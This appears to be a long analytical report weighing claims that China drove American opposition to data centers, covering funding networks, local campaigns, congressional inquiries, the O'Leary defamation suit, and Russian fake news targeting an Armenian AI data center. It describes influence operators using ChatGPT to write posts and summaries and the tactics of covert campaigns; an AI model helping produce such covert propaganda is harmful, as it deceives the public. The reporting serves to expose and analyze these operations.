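Lyman describes three groups of organizations. The table shows where the money came from, what the recipients did about data centers, and how far the evidence connects them to the Chinese government.

| Source of the money | Recipients | What they did about data centers | Connection to the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai | Six US nonprofits, about $278 million from 2017 to 2023 | One attacked two Meta projects; others wrote mostly about chips and AI companies | Close political alignment, but no public evidence of instructions about data centers |
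| Six foreign-linked charities, mostly European | Many US advocacy groups, more than $2 billion | Some signed a letter demanding a national moratorium | None shown |
| Not established | The Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) | Joined 21 local campaigns, and led at least one | Inferred from its ties to Singham-funded groups |

There is little doubt that Singham sympathizes with the Chinese government. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that the groups he funded produced material closely aligned with Chinese government positions, shared staff and offices, and reposted one another's work. Masley rejects most of Lyman's case but accepts this part, adding that Singham shared a Shanghai office with a Chinese media company and attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad.

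The evidence that Beijing supplies the money is thinner. Lyman relies on a 2024 chargesheet in which police in Delhi called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of a related network in India. A chargesheet sets out what the police allege, but in his conclusion Lyman calls the payments "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government. Singham also had plenty of his own money. A companion website, also titled *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, lists the reported 2017 sale price of his software consultancy as $785 million, nearly three times what the six nonprofits received.

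It is also hard to connect this money to the opposition to data centers. The $278 million covers a period before most of the local fights began. According to Masley, more than $235 million of it went to two groups, the People's Support Foundation and the Justice and Education Fund, and Lyman's first report describes no data center work by either. Much of the material the report cites is about other subjects. Tricontinental, a think tank that Singham funds, has argued against American controls on chip exports since 2021. Peoples Dispatch, a news outlet in the network, attacked AI products from Anthropic and Palantir in an article about the war on Iran.

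The clearest example is a January 2026 article by CodePink, an anti-war group that gets about a quarter of its budget from the network. The article criticized Meta's projects in Louisiana and Wyoming. Masley dates the network's first coverage focused on data centers to mid-2025. By then, local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects.

Lyman argues that public reporting already justifies requiring the network to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act covers people who act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. Agreeing with Beijing is not enough, however closely the articles match its positions. A contract or message with instructions for one of these groups to oppose data centers would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one.

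The largest figure in the report is the more than $2 billion that six foreign-linked charities gave to American advocacy groups, mostly over ten-year periods. The donors are Western and include the foundations of Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, founded by British billionaire Alan Parker. The money supported climate work and many other causes, and some of the recipients now oppose data centers. Lyman writes that a "significant portion" goes to groups driving the campaign, but he doesn't say how much they spent on it.

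His "cleanest single chain" begins with a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 that organization was one of more than 230 that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium bill 107 days later. These facts don't show that the grant paid for the signature or that one signatory shaped the bill. Lyman sees the 107 days as a sign of coordination, but that is not unusually fast, and Sanders had already called for a moratorium in December. Masley checked 231 signatories and found two with ties to Singham's network, both loose.

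The report connects the Oak Foundation to China through grants, including one of $1 million in 2018, to reduce emissions from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. A Western foundation paid to change what China builds, so the grants are poor evidence of Chinese influence on the foundation. The moratorium bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards. Masley points out that the ban would cover China, which makes Beijing an unlikely backer.

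### The local campaigns

Lyman's second report is more persuasive because it deals with particular places. It describes 21 campaigns in 14 states involving the PSL, a small socialist party. Lyman counts 10 local moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or withdrawn projects, and estimates that $23.6 billion in investment was delayed, reduced or blocked.

Five projects make up that total. A $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin, accounts for just over half of it. According to Masley, an ordinary residents' group led the opposition there and the PSL provided support. Another $3.6 billion comes from a project that Tucson rejected but that is going ahead on county land outside the city. In Monterey Park, California, the PSL was one of six partners in a coalition, and about 86% of voters approved a permanent ban. The PSL won about 168,000 votes nationwide in 2024, so it is unlikely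 to have produced that majority.

The strongest case is Prince George's County, Maryland, where a developer wanted to build a $5 billion project on the site of a former shopping mall. The local NPR station described the PSL as leading the fight against data centers in the county. The party trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that collected 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permitting. The PSL probably made a difference there, though it needed thousands of residents who already disliked the idea.

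Even in Maryland, the link to Singham is uncertain. The party's leadership overlaps heavily with that of nonprofits he funds, but Masley says the report does not show that he funds the party, which was founded in 2004. Lyman relies on a former associate of Singham's who says the PSL controls two of the nonprofits. If the associate is right, the party may be directing organizations that Singham funds. That is worth investigating, but it is not evidence of orders from Beijing.

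Lyman is more careful than some of the people who cite him. He leaves it to investigators to determine whether foreign state media, Singham's network and the foreign billionaires' charities "formally coordinate", and in his second report he calls American opposition "real and mostly homegrown".

### What Chinese state media published

Chinese state outlets criticize American data centers under their own names. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for a "major spike in energy prices" in parts of the US. China Daily ran an article about rising American electricity bills in March 2026, and the following month Global Times described how difficult it is to build data centers in America. Lyman calls this an open campaign. He told Congress that the criticism was a "double standard" because China subsidizes up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centers, IANS reported.

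The subsidies are a good reason to doubt that these outlets care much about American households, but they don't make the coverage false or influential. Graham Webster, a China researcher at Stanford, said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that it was "totally normal" for China's English-language media to pick up stories from American news. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw a wider pattern of state media and connected actors using legitimate grievances to make the US look bad. Both could be right, since an editor in Beijing can copy an American story both because it is news and because it is unflattering.

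CGTN's video made a similar argument about prices roughly three months before the covert posts that Linvill recovered. The similarity might reflect a common line from Beijing, but the operators of the covert accounts were working from an American newspaper, and CGTN could easily have used one too. Linvill told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

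Lyman also treats a panel that Sanders held in April as the "culmination of an influence campaign". Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese AI governance experts with government ties. Lyman told WIRED that the event was "such an obvious psyop" and had prompted his research. Chan replied that prominent Chinese AI experts are bound to advise the government. Chan's point is sensible, even though Xue has a nonresident position at Brookings, where Chan works. The panel was also about existential risk from AI, not data centers.

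### How the industry used the claims

Pro-AI groups were making similar accusations before OpenAI published its findings. The example posts they gave Axios came from accounts in South Asia, Africa, Poland and Bangladesh, and none came from an account in China. One post repeated a New York Times story about a data center in Georgia. The groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many posts came from China and its proxies.

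Chuck Flint, whose Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity opposes regulating data centers, still asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country came to her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA said that companies always blame "outside agitators" to avoid criticism. Donaghy also has an interest in the dispute, since Lyman lists Greenpeace among the groups that Wyss funds, but funding from a Swiss donor does not show that Greenpeace is a front for China.

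Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind Utah's Stratos Project, made the most specific accusations. In a May video, he used a graphic from Lyman's report to argue that foreign influence was fueling opposition to his project, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. He also said on Fox News that his team had examined IP addresses and found two "cells" in Utah working for China: Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates. Platforms do not normally show users the IP addresses of commenters, so it is unclear how his team could have obtained them.

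O'Leary also said that tax forms proved his case. He called the evidence "irrefutable" and promised to publish it that day, FOX 13 reported. NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in the previous decade. The group's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that the Communist Party sent millions of dollars. The revenue figure doesn't identify every donor, but it is hard to reconcile with that claim. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate said nobody paid the firm to make content about the project.

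O'Leary admitted on 25 June that he had no evidence of Chinese funding, after a legal demand from his targets, according to their complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026). Fox host Maria Bartiromo apologized on air the next day, according to KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News*. The two organizations and their founders still sued him and Fox News for defamation in July.

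O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and welcomed the chance to examine the groups' funding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*). Fox said it had corrected the record and would defend itself. If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, it could produce better evidence about the groups' funding than anything O'Leary offered on television.

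### Letters, investigations and a hearing

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was already discussing the theory in March. Domino Theory quotes him as saying that China would exploit the free press to stop Americans from building data centers. On 4 June he and two subcommittee chairmen asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June. Their sources included Lyman's first report and one from Power The Future, an energy advocacy group. Masley says the Power The Future report is about European donors.

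E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* describes the evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and alleged ideological alignment. The industry association TechNet welcomed the request and called the evidence "compelling". Neither the committee nor the FBI appears to have said publicly whether the briefing took place.

Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department on 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings. Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may know more than he can say in public, but he cited only Lyman's first report and the 2023 New York Times investigation. Cotton (2026) wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the Singham network's "ultimate paymaster". The phrase appears in Lyman's report as an allegation by the Delhi police. Cotton also mentioned the $2 billion without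 saying that it came from European donors. Because his letter was about a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", a reader would easily assume the money was Chinese. He did accept that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

On 21 July, six House Republicans sent the department another letter, citing both Lyman and OpenAI. Gooden (2026) and his cosigners asked whether any groups should have registered under FARA and whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence. These are reasonable questions for investigators, but OpenAI's report does not support the funding claims, because it found fake accounts rather than payments to American groups. The lawmakers also did not mention OpenAI's finding that the campaign had failed to spread.

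Congress was interested in Singham before data centers became part of the case. The House Ways and Means Committee, chaired by Jason Smith, questioned one of his groups in September 2025. In April 2026, before Lyman published his report, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine groups in the network. By September they were accusing China of exploiting tax-exempt groups to fight data centers, according to Nomani and Mizell.

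The most serious inquiry is a federal grand jury investigation of Singham, which became public in late June. Schaper reports in *American Socialists’ Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation* that the Justice Department confirmed the investigation to the Daily Wire. Prosecutors were looking into possible wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026). They had announced no charges when ADN Cuba reported on the inquiry. Subpoenaed bank records could show where Singham's money came from, which outsiders have not been able to establish. But a fraud conviction would not show that anyone in China had told his groups to oppose data centers.

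Lyman presented his case at the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on 15 September. Legis1 listed the other scheduled witnesses as Mike Gonzalez of the Heritage Foundation and Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation. The list included nobody from OpenAI, X or the Clemson team that had examined the accounts. Johnson testified that Beijing "cannot simply command" American activists and has to cultivate relationships instead. If he is right, investigators might never find an order from Beijing, but they would still need evidence of those relationships and their effects.

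Bill Huizenga, the Republican chairman, said the aim was to expose hidden funding and artificial amplification without restricting protected speech. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny. She also wanted Congress to examine Trump's foreign business relationships and his administration's handling of advanced chip exports. Legis1 noted that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, had announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center and the transfer of its functions to other intelligence offices.

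The requests continued after the midterms. On 3 December Pat Fallon, one of the six House members who had written in July, asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*). The price and state match those of the Prince George's County project in Lyman's second report. By then Lyman had called for a law requiring nonprofits to disclose foreign funding for policy advocacy, but Congress does not appear to have passed one.

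### China as a campaign issue

Trump said of the backlash that "a big part of it is China", according to Masley. In August, before X's announcement, Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, told the state's business council that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China". Alabama Daily News (2026) reported that his Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, was campaigning for a one-year moratorium, so Tuberville could use the claim about China to answer a popular local proposal.

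Other Republicans treated the complaints as real. Ken Paxton, running for the Senate in Texas, proposed a plan to beat China in AI while protecting residents from data center costs and banning Chinese technology from the facilities (Medeiros, 2026, *Ken Paxton Unveils ‘Texas First’ Data Center Plan to Protect Grid, Communities*).

Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had once courted the industry, went further by stopping projects until the state had audited them. He gave Texans' "safety and quality of life" as his priority in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). He later said the companies "dug their own grave" by failing to win community support, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to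 skeptic* that Trump called Abbott's change of position an economic "mistake".

Jim Prosser, a Silicon Valley communications consultant who used to run corporate communications at Twitter, thought agreement between Abbott and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, made a Chinese plot unlikely. He told Axios that large technology companies now wanted to use the China story as their message. Agreement between the parties doesn't rule out interference, since foreign operators could try to influence both. But it is hard to believe that a few obscure accounts or Marxist nonprofits persuaded Abbott, whose party is making most of the accusations.

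Blaming China also did little to protect the Utah project's supporters. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the state senate president, one of the project's biggest advocates, lost his reelection bid, as did two county commissioners who had voted for it. O'Leary halved the project's planned area to 20,000 acres.

### The conflict of interest

Samuel Woolley objects that the reports on Chinese data center propaganda come from companies with an interest in construction. The objection also applies to Lyman's work. His institute is not a technology company, but it promotes American computing infrastructure, and he used to work for a company in that business. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check each of his links. Several fail that check, though not because of the conflict, and his Maryland example holds up reasonably well despite it.

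OpenAI's conclusions were inconvenient for its own industry, which is the best answer to Woolley. The Next Web (2026) reported that Ben Nimmo told reporters this "was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". A company trying to blame local opposition on China would have had little reason to say that, or to say that the posts had failed to spread. This makes it more likely that OpenAI was reporting what it found. OpenAI still had a conflict of interest, because it chose which cases and details to publish, and a headline about Chinese interference could help the company even if the report was careful.

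Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's findings to fuel claims by Republicans and pro-AI voices. Some commentary tied the operators to Beijing more firmly than OpenAI had. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes them as "working on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI had said the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial clients, and had not said who ordered the posts.

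People don't always conclude what suits their interests, either. Masley thinks much of the public alarm about data centers is mistaken, so it would have been convenient for him to blame a Chinese plot. He looked for one, but traced the alarm mostly to American newspapers, climate groups and disputes over land use.

### Whether a failed campaign deserves attention

Some people who accept that the covert posts had little effect still want them exposed. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues, for example, that Americans weighing real objections to data centers do not need foreign interference. OpenAI called the campaign significant because it showed operators "testing narratives against AI infrastructure". Chan was cautious about its impact but thought it was "worth tracking".

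This seems right, because operators who fail with one set of accounts can try another subject or platform, and investigators who wait for a campaign to succeed will start late. Exposure also gives other platforms and researchers something to search for, as Linvill showed by using a hashtag from X's screenshots.

None of that requires treating residents as suspects. The Utah plaintiffs say O'Leary's accusations cost them money and exposed them to continuing threats to their physical safety. According to the complaint, Finlayson, one of the people O'Leary named, had appeared in only one video about O'Leary's project.

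## Chinese and Russian messaging against AI outside the United States

Only one similar covert campaign outside the United States is well documented, a Russian one about a data center in Armenia. No public report appears to describe a covert campaign against AI or data centers in the European Union, Britain, Canada or Australia. The "Tech and Tariffs" team requested content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese for readers abroad, but OpenAI describes that content as criticism of the US as an ally.

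Much of the writing about AI and foreign influence covers propagandists' use of AI as a tool rather than their messaging about it. A network may use AI to write its posts without taking a position on AI. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), for example, dates the use of AI by networks linked to China and Russia to at least 2022.

### Fake reports about an Armenian data center

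Firebird, a US and Armenian company, has built the first large AI data center in the Caucasus at Hrazdan, with support from both governments. The first phase cost about $500 million. The second phase, which US Vice President JD Vance announced during a visit to Armenia in February 2026, would bring the total to about $4 billion. Russia has reason to dislike the project because Armenia has been moving toward the West and froze its participation in a Russian-led military alliance in 2024.

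*CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes three fakes that appeared shortly before the center opened. It attributes them to CopyCop, a Russian network that other researchers call Storm-1516.

| First seen (2026) | Supposed source | Claim | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | TechCrunch | A magnitude 7.4 earthquake could soon hit the site | Low |
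| 30 June | Gizmodo, under a real reporter's name | Power failures could make the investment unsustainable | No figure, but far fewer than the third |
| 7 July | Iran's military | The center gathers intelligence for the US, so Iran may strike it | More than 1.6 million |

The earthquake story, the most elaborate, came with an AI-generated recording in which a real Armenian engineer, Armen Der Kiureghian, appeared to doubt that the center would open on 5 July. The fake article predicted an earthquake within 35 days and credited the forecast to Armenia's seismic service. PanARMENIAN.Net's *False quake warning targets Armenia AI project* reports that the head of the service told reporters the service had not issued such a warning and could not issue one. Firebird opened the center on 8 August, after the 35 days had passed.

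The Gizmodo imitation was sloppier. *Gizmodo Did NOT Publish Article About $4 Billion Firebird Datacenter In Armenia* (Malashenko, 2026) found that the supposed author's name linked to a page about a different journalist. The fake article had no interviews or links to outside sources.

The evidence for a Russian source is strongest for the first fake. Recorded Future found that the file controlling the fake TechCrunch site's appearance matched those on earlier CopyCop sites imitating Haaretz, Euronews and Politico. The Gnida Project, a separate research group, also attributed the video to CopyCop, and Alethea attributed both the first and second fakes to Storm-1516. For the second, Recorded Future cites a familiar pattern of domain registration and hosting, plus four accounts it already tracked. Registration and hosting are weak evidence alone, since the companies involved have many ordinary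 customers. The published evidence is weakest for the third fake, which had the most views. Recorded Future mentions no website in its published findings and relies on the accounts that spread the video.

Researchers have traced the network further up its chain of command than anyone has traced the Chinese accounts. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, which ran the Russian accounts of 2016. It also cites US sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for directing and subsidizing deepfakes and disinformation. This is decent evidence of a link to the Russian state, but it doesn't show who chose Firebird as a target.

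Recorded Future interprets the rising views as a sign of a growing audience, but three posts about different subjects are weak evidence of a trend. One post by @SprinterPress received more than 1.4 million of the 1.6 million views. The same account had helped spread the Gizmodo fake a week earlier, and that drew far fewer views. The earthquake video also drew few views, even though an account with more than 166,000 followers shared it. The most likely explanation is that people were interested in a possible Iranian attack and few cared about a data center's power supply.

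View counts can also be artificially inflated. Euronews' *Pro-Kremlin actors launch large scale disinformation campaign targeting Armenia's elections* reported that researchers thought this had happened to some earlier posts about Armenia. Nobody has shown this for the Firebird videos. Even if many of its views were fake, the third video would still have reached far more people than any known post from the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts.

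### What Russia and China said openly

Russian television later made a similar accusation under its own name. The state channel Rossiya 24 broadcast a long report on Firebird, according to Times.am's *Россия 24-ի աղմկահարույց ռեպորտաժն ու Երևանի արձագանքը. Ի՞նչ է կատարվում Firebird կենտրոնում* (2026). By 30 September, Armenia's technology minister, Davit Tadevosyan, was already responding to claims on Russian channels that the center was meant for intelligence work. He asked whether the accusers had any concrete facts, according to PAN.am's *Minister calls Russian claims about Firebird AI politicized*.

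Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, took up the theme in October, saying that Western intelligence agencies could use such centers against Russia, Iran and other countries in the region, and that American law would give Washington access to Armenians' data. Firebird replied that its US export license allows only civilian use, as PAN.am's *Firebird AI denies Russian claims about intelligence activities* reported. That answers the claim about intelligence agencies better than the one about data access, because a center limited to civilian work could still receive a legal demand for data. But Shevtsov offered no evidence that anyone had used the center for spying.

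Shevtsov also warned of an electricity shortage. Firebird plans to expand the center to 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, according to *El centro de datos estadounidense en Armenia podría usarse contra Rusia* in Sardarabad, an Armenian newspaper in Buenos Aires. The first phase uses 18 megawatts, so the expanded center would need nearly 17 times as much power, and it is reasonable to ask where a small country would get it. But Shevtsov was not neutral, since he also questioned the US and France as partners for Armenia's next nuclear plant, which Russia's state nuclear company hopes to build.

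Armenians had raised doubts before any of the fakes appeared. In December 2025 Epress.am reported that Firebird had not responded to interview requests and seemed to have no record of building AI data centers. Like the "Data Center Bandwagon" posts, the fakes exploited a target that already had real critics. Unlike the Chinese team, which linked to genuine news, the Russian team invented an earthquake.

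Most of the other open messaging Alethea found was about American data centers, though some was for readers outside the United States. About 46 Chinese state media articles contrasted China's success in building computing capacity with American failure, and Chinese news portals repeated the message to readers in China. Portal Kombat, a Russian-linked network of hundreds of sites in several languages, claimed that "hastily built techno-warehouses" were taking Americans' fresh water. Alethea gives no readership figures for any of this messaging.

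### Warnings in Australia

In Australia, warnings about foreign messaging against AI came before any known case. James Paterson, the opposition's defense spokesman, said in July that authoritarian states might try to "throw sand in the gears" of AI adoption. Brown (2026), in *AI rollout is a national security 'imperative'*, also quoted Jarryd Williamson, who saw "little reason to think Australia will be exempt". Williamson directs the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to Paterson's Liberal Party.

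Williamson's opinion piece *We can’t let data centre fears become a national security vulnerability* relied on American evidence, citing OpenAI's June report and the coverage of foreign state media. He wrote that such campaigns "work because the anxiety they exploit is real", but OpenAI had found that the campaign it reported on did not work. He also wrote that the accounts were run "most likely for government clients", which goes further than OpenAI, which did not say who ordered the posts.

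The warnings appeared two days before the prime minister was due to speak about regulating AI. His party had proposed requiring data center developers to prevent increases in electricity prices, and business groups were lobbying against heavy requirements. Williamson called the debate legitimate and sensibly asked Australian agencies to look for such campaigns and publish what they find. However, he had no Australian example at the time of the risk he was describing.

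### The International Burke Institute

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on 25 August promoted Russia's standing and attacked Western governments, and was not about AI. It is still a useful comparison because OpenAI exposed it only 11 weeks after the Chinese campaigns, and its operators also used ChatGPT but had more success with a different method.

The International Burke Institute's main product was a "sovereignty index" that put Russia in a favorable light. The index ranked the US first, which made it more convincing than a list with Russia at the top would have been. The institute's country reports were harsh. One described France as a safe that a former Rothschild banker had opened and was selling off in parts. Another gave the US the world's highest sovereignty score but accused Trump of voluntarily giving up autonomy on a visit to Beijing.

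To appear authoritative, the institute's site claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and filled its pages with copied academic work, some of it under the wrong names. It credited an article on migration, for instance, to an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. According to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the list also included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

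ChatGPT played a minor part in this. The operators asked it in Russian for posts promoting the institute on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, and for replies to real Substack writers. One operator also had it draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Türkiye and the US, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. The summaries were probably for a boss or a client, much like the Chinese teams' work reports.

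The institute rejected the accusation and said that other people's use of its work does not in itself prove cooperation or funding. That point is correct, and OpenAI admits that it cannot determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute or to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it. But in its reply, the institute did not explain the copied articles or the experts who had never heard of it. The evidence of deception is stronger than the evidence about who controlled the institute.

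OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, two categories above the rating in its June report. Typical posts had few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. If all 12 were that size, they had between 120,000 and 240,000 followers, counting people once for each channel they followed. OpenAI does not say how many of the followers were real or what other signs of breakout it saw, so the rating could be slightly too high.

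The difference in reach probably has more to do with how long the accounts lasted than with how well the posts were written. People could follow the Russian operators' channels for months, whereas X suspended the recovered data center accounts after two or three posts. The Chinese team's plan for Facebook was closer to the Russian approach, but there is no evidence that the team carried it out. The Telegram figures do not measure demand for anti-AI posts, because the one channel that OpenAI describes in detail mostly criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

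### Whether the cases are about AI

The Armenian fakes appear to be part of a broader campaign against the country's turn to the West. Long before the first Firebird fake, NewsGuard (2025) counted 18 false Russian claims about Armenia, with 45 million views in total. Armenia was Storm-1516's most frequent target from April 2025 to April 2026, according to research cited in *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation*. DFRLab examined 45 of the network's campaigns against the country. The network had attacked Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan for months, and it began targeting Firebird only after he won reelection in June.

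The network's accounts had also spread a false story in March about an American-backed transport route through southern Armenia. Recorded Future expects the network to attack an American nuclear reactor deal and a minerals agreement next. These targets suggest that the network objects to American involvement rather than to AI, since a campaign against AI would be more likely to target data centers in other countries.

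Russian operations elsewhere in Europe also appear to have general political aims. Google's researchers think the operations are trying to divide the EU and NATO, according to SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, identified elections as a primary focus in 2025, when Russia targeted votes in Germany, Poland, Romania and several other countries. However, researchers who concentrate on elections could overlook a few posts about a local data center, and the 2025 findings predate this year's disputes. Operators could now exploit local protests against data centers in Europe, which Euronews' *Бум дата-центров в Европе вызвал протесты местных жителей* (2026) reported on 30 November.

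The pro-China accounts that Two Six Technologies studied boast about China's AI, so they are not hostile to AI itself. Their posts about Japan in 2026 called Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi an American puppet. The accounts criticize American power in general, and AI has become one of the more prominent subjects of that criticism. A covert campaign against a European or Japanese AI project with no American backing would be better evidence of an anti-AI aim, but no such case is publicly known.

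The motive may make little difference to Firebird. The fakes named its project, appeared just before its opening and included warnings to investors that they could lose their money. In these ways, they resembled the Chinese attacks on rare-earth companies more than the "Data Center Bandwagon" posts did.
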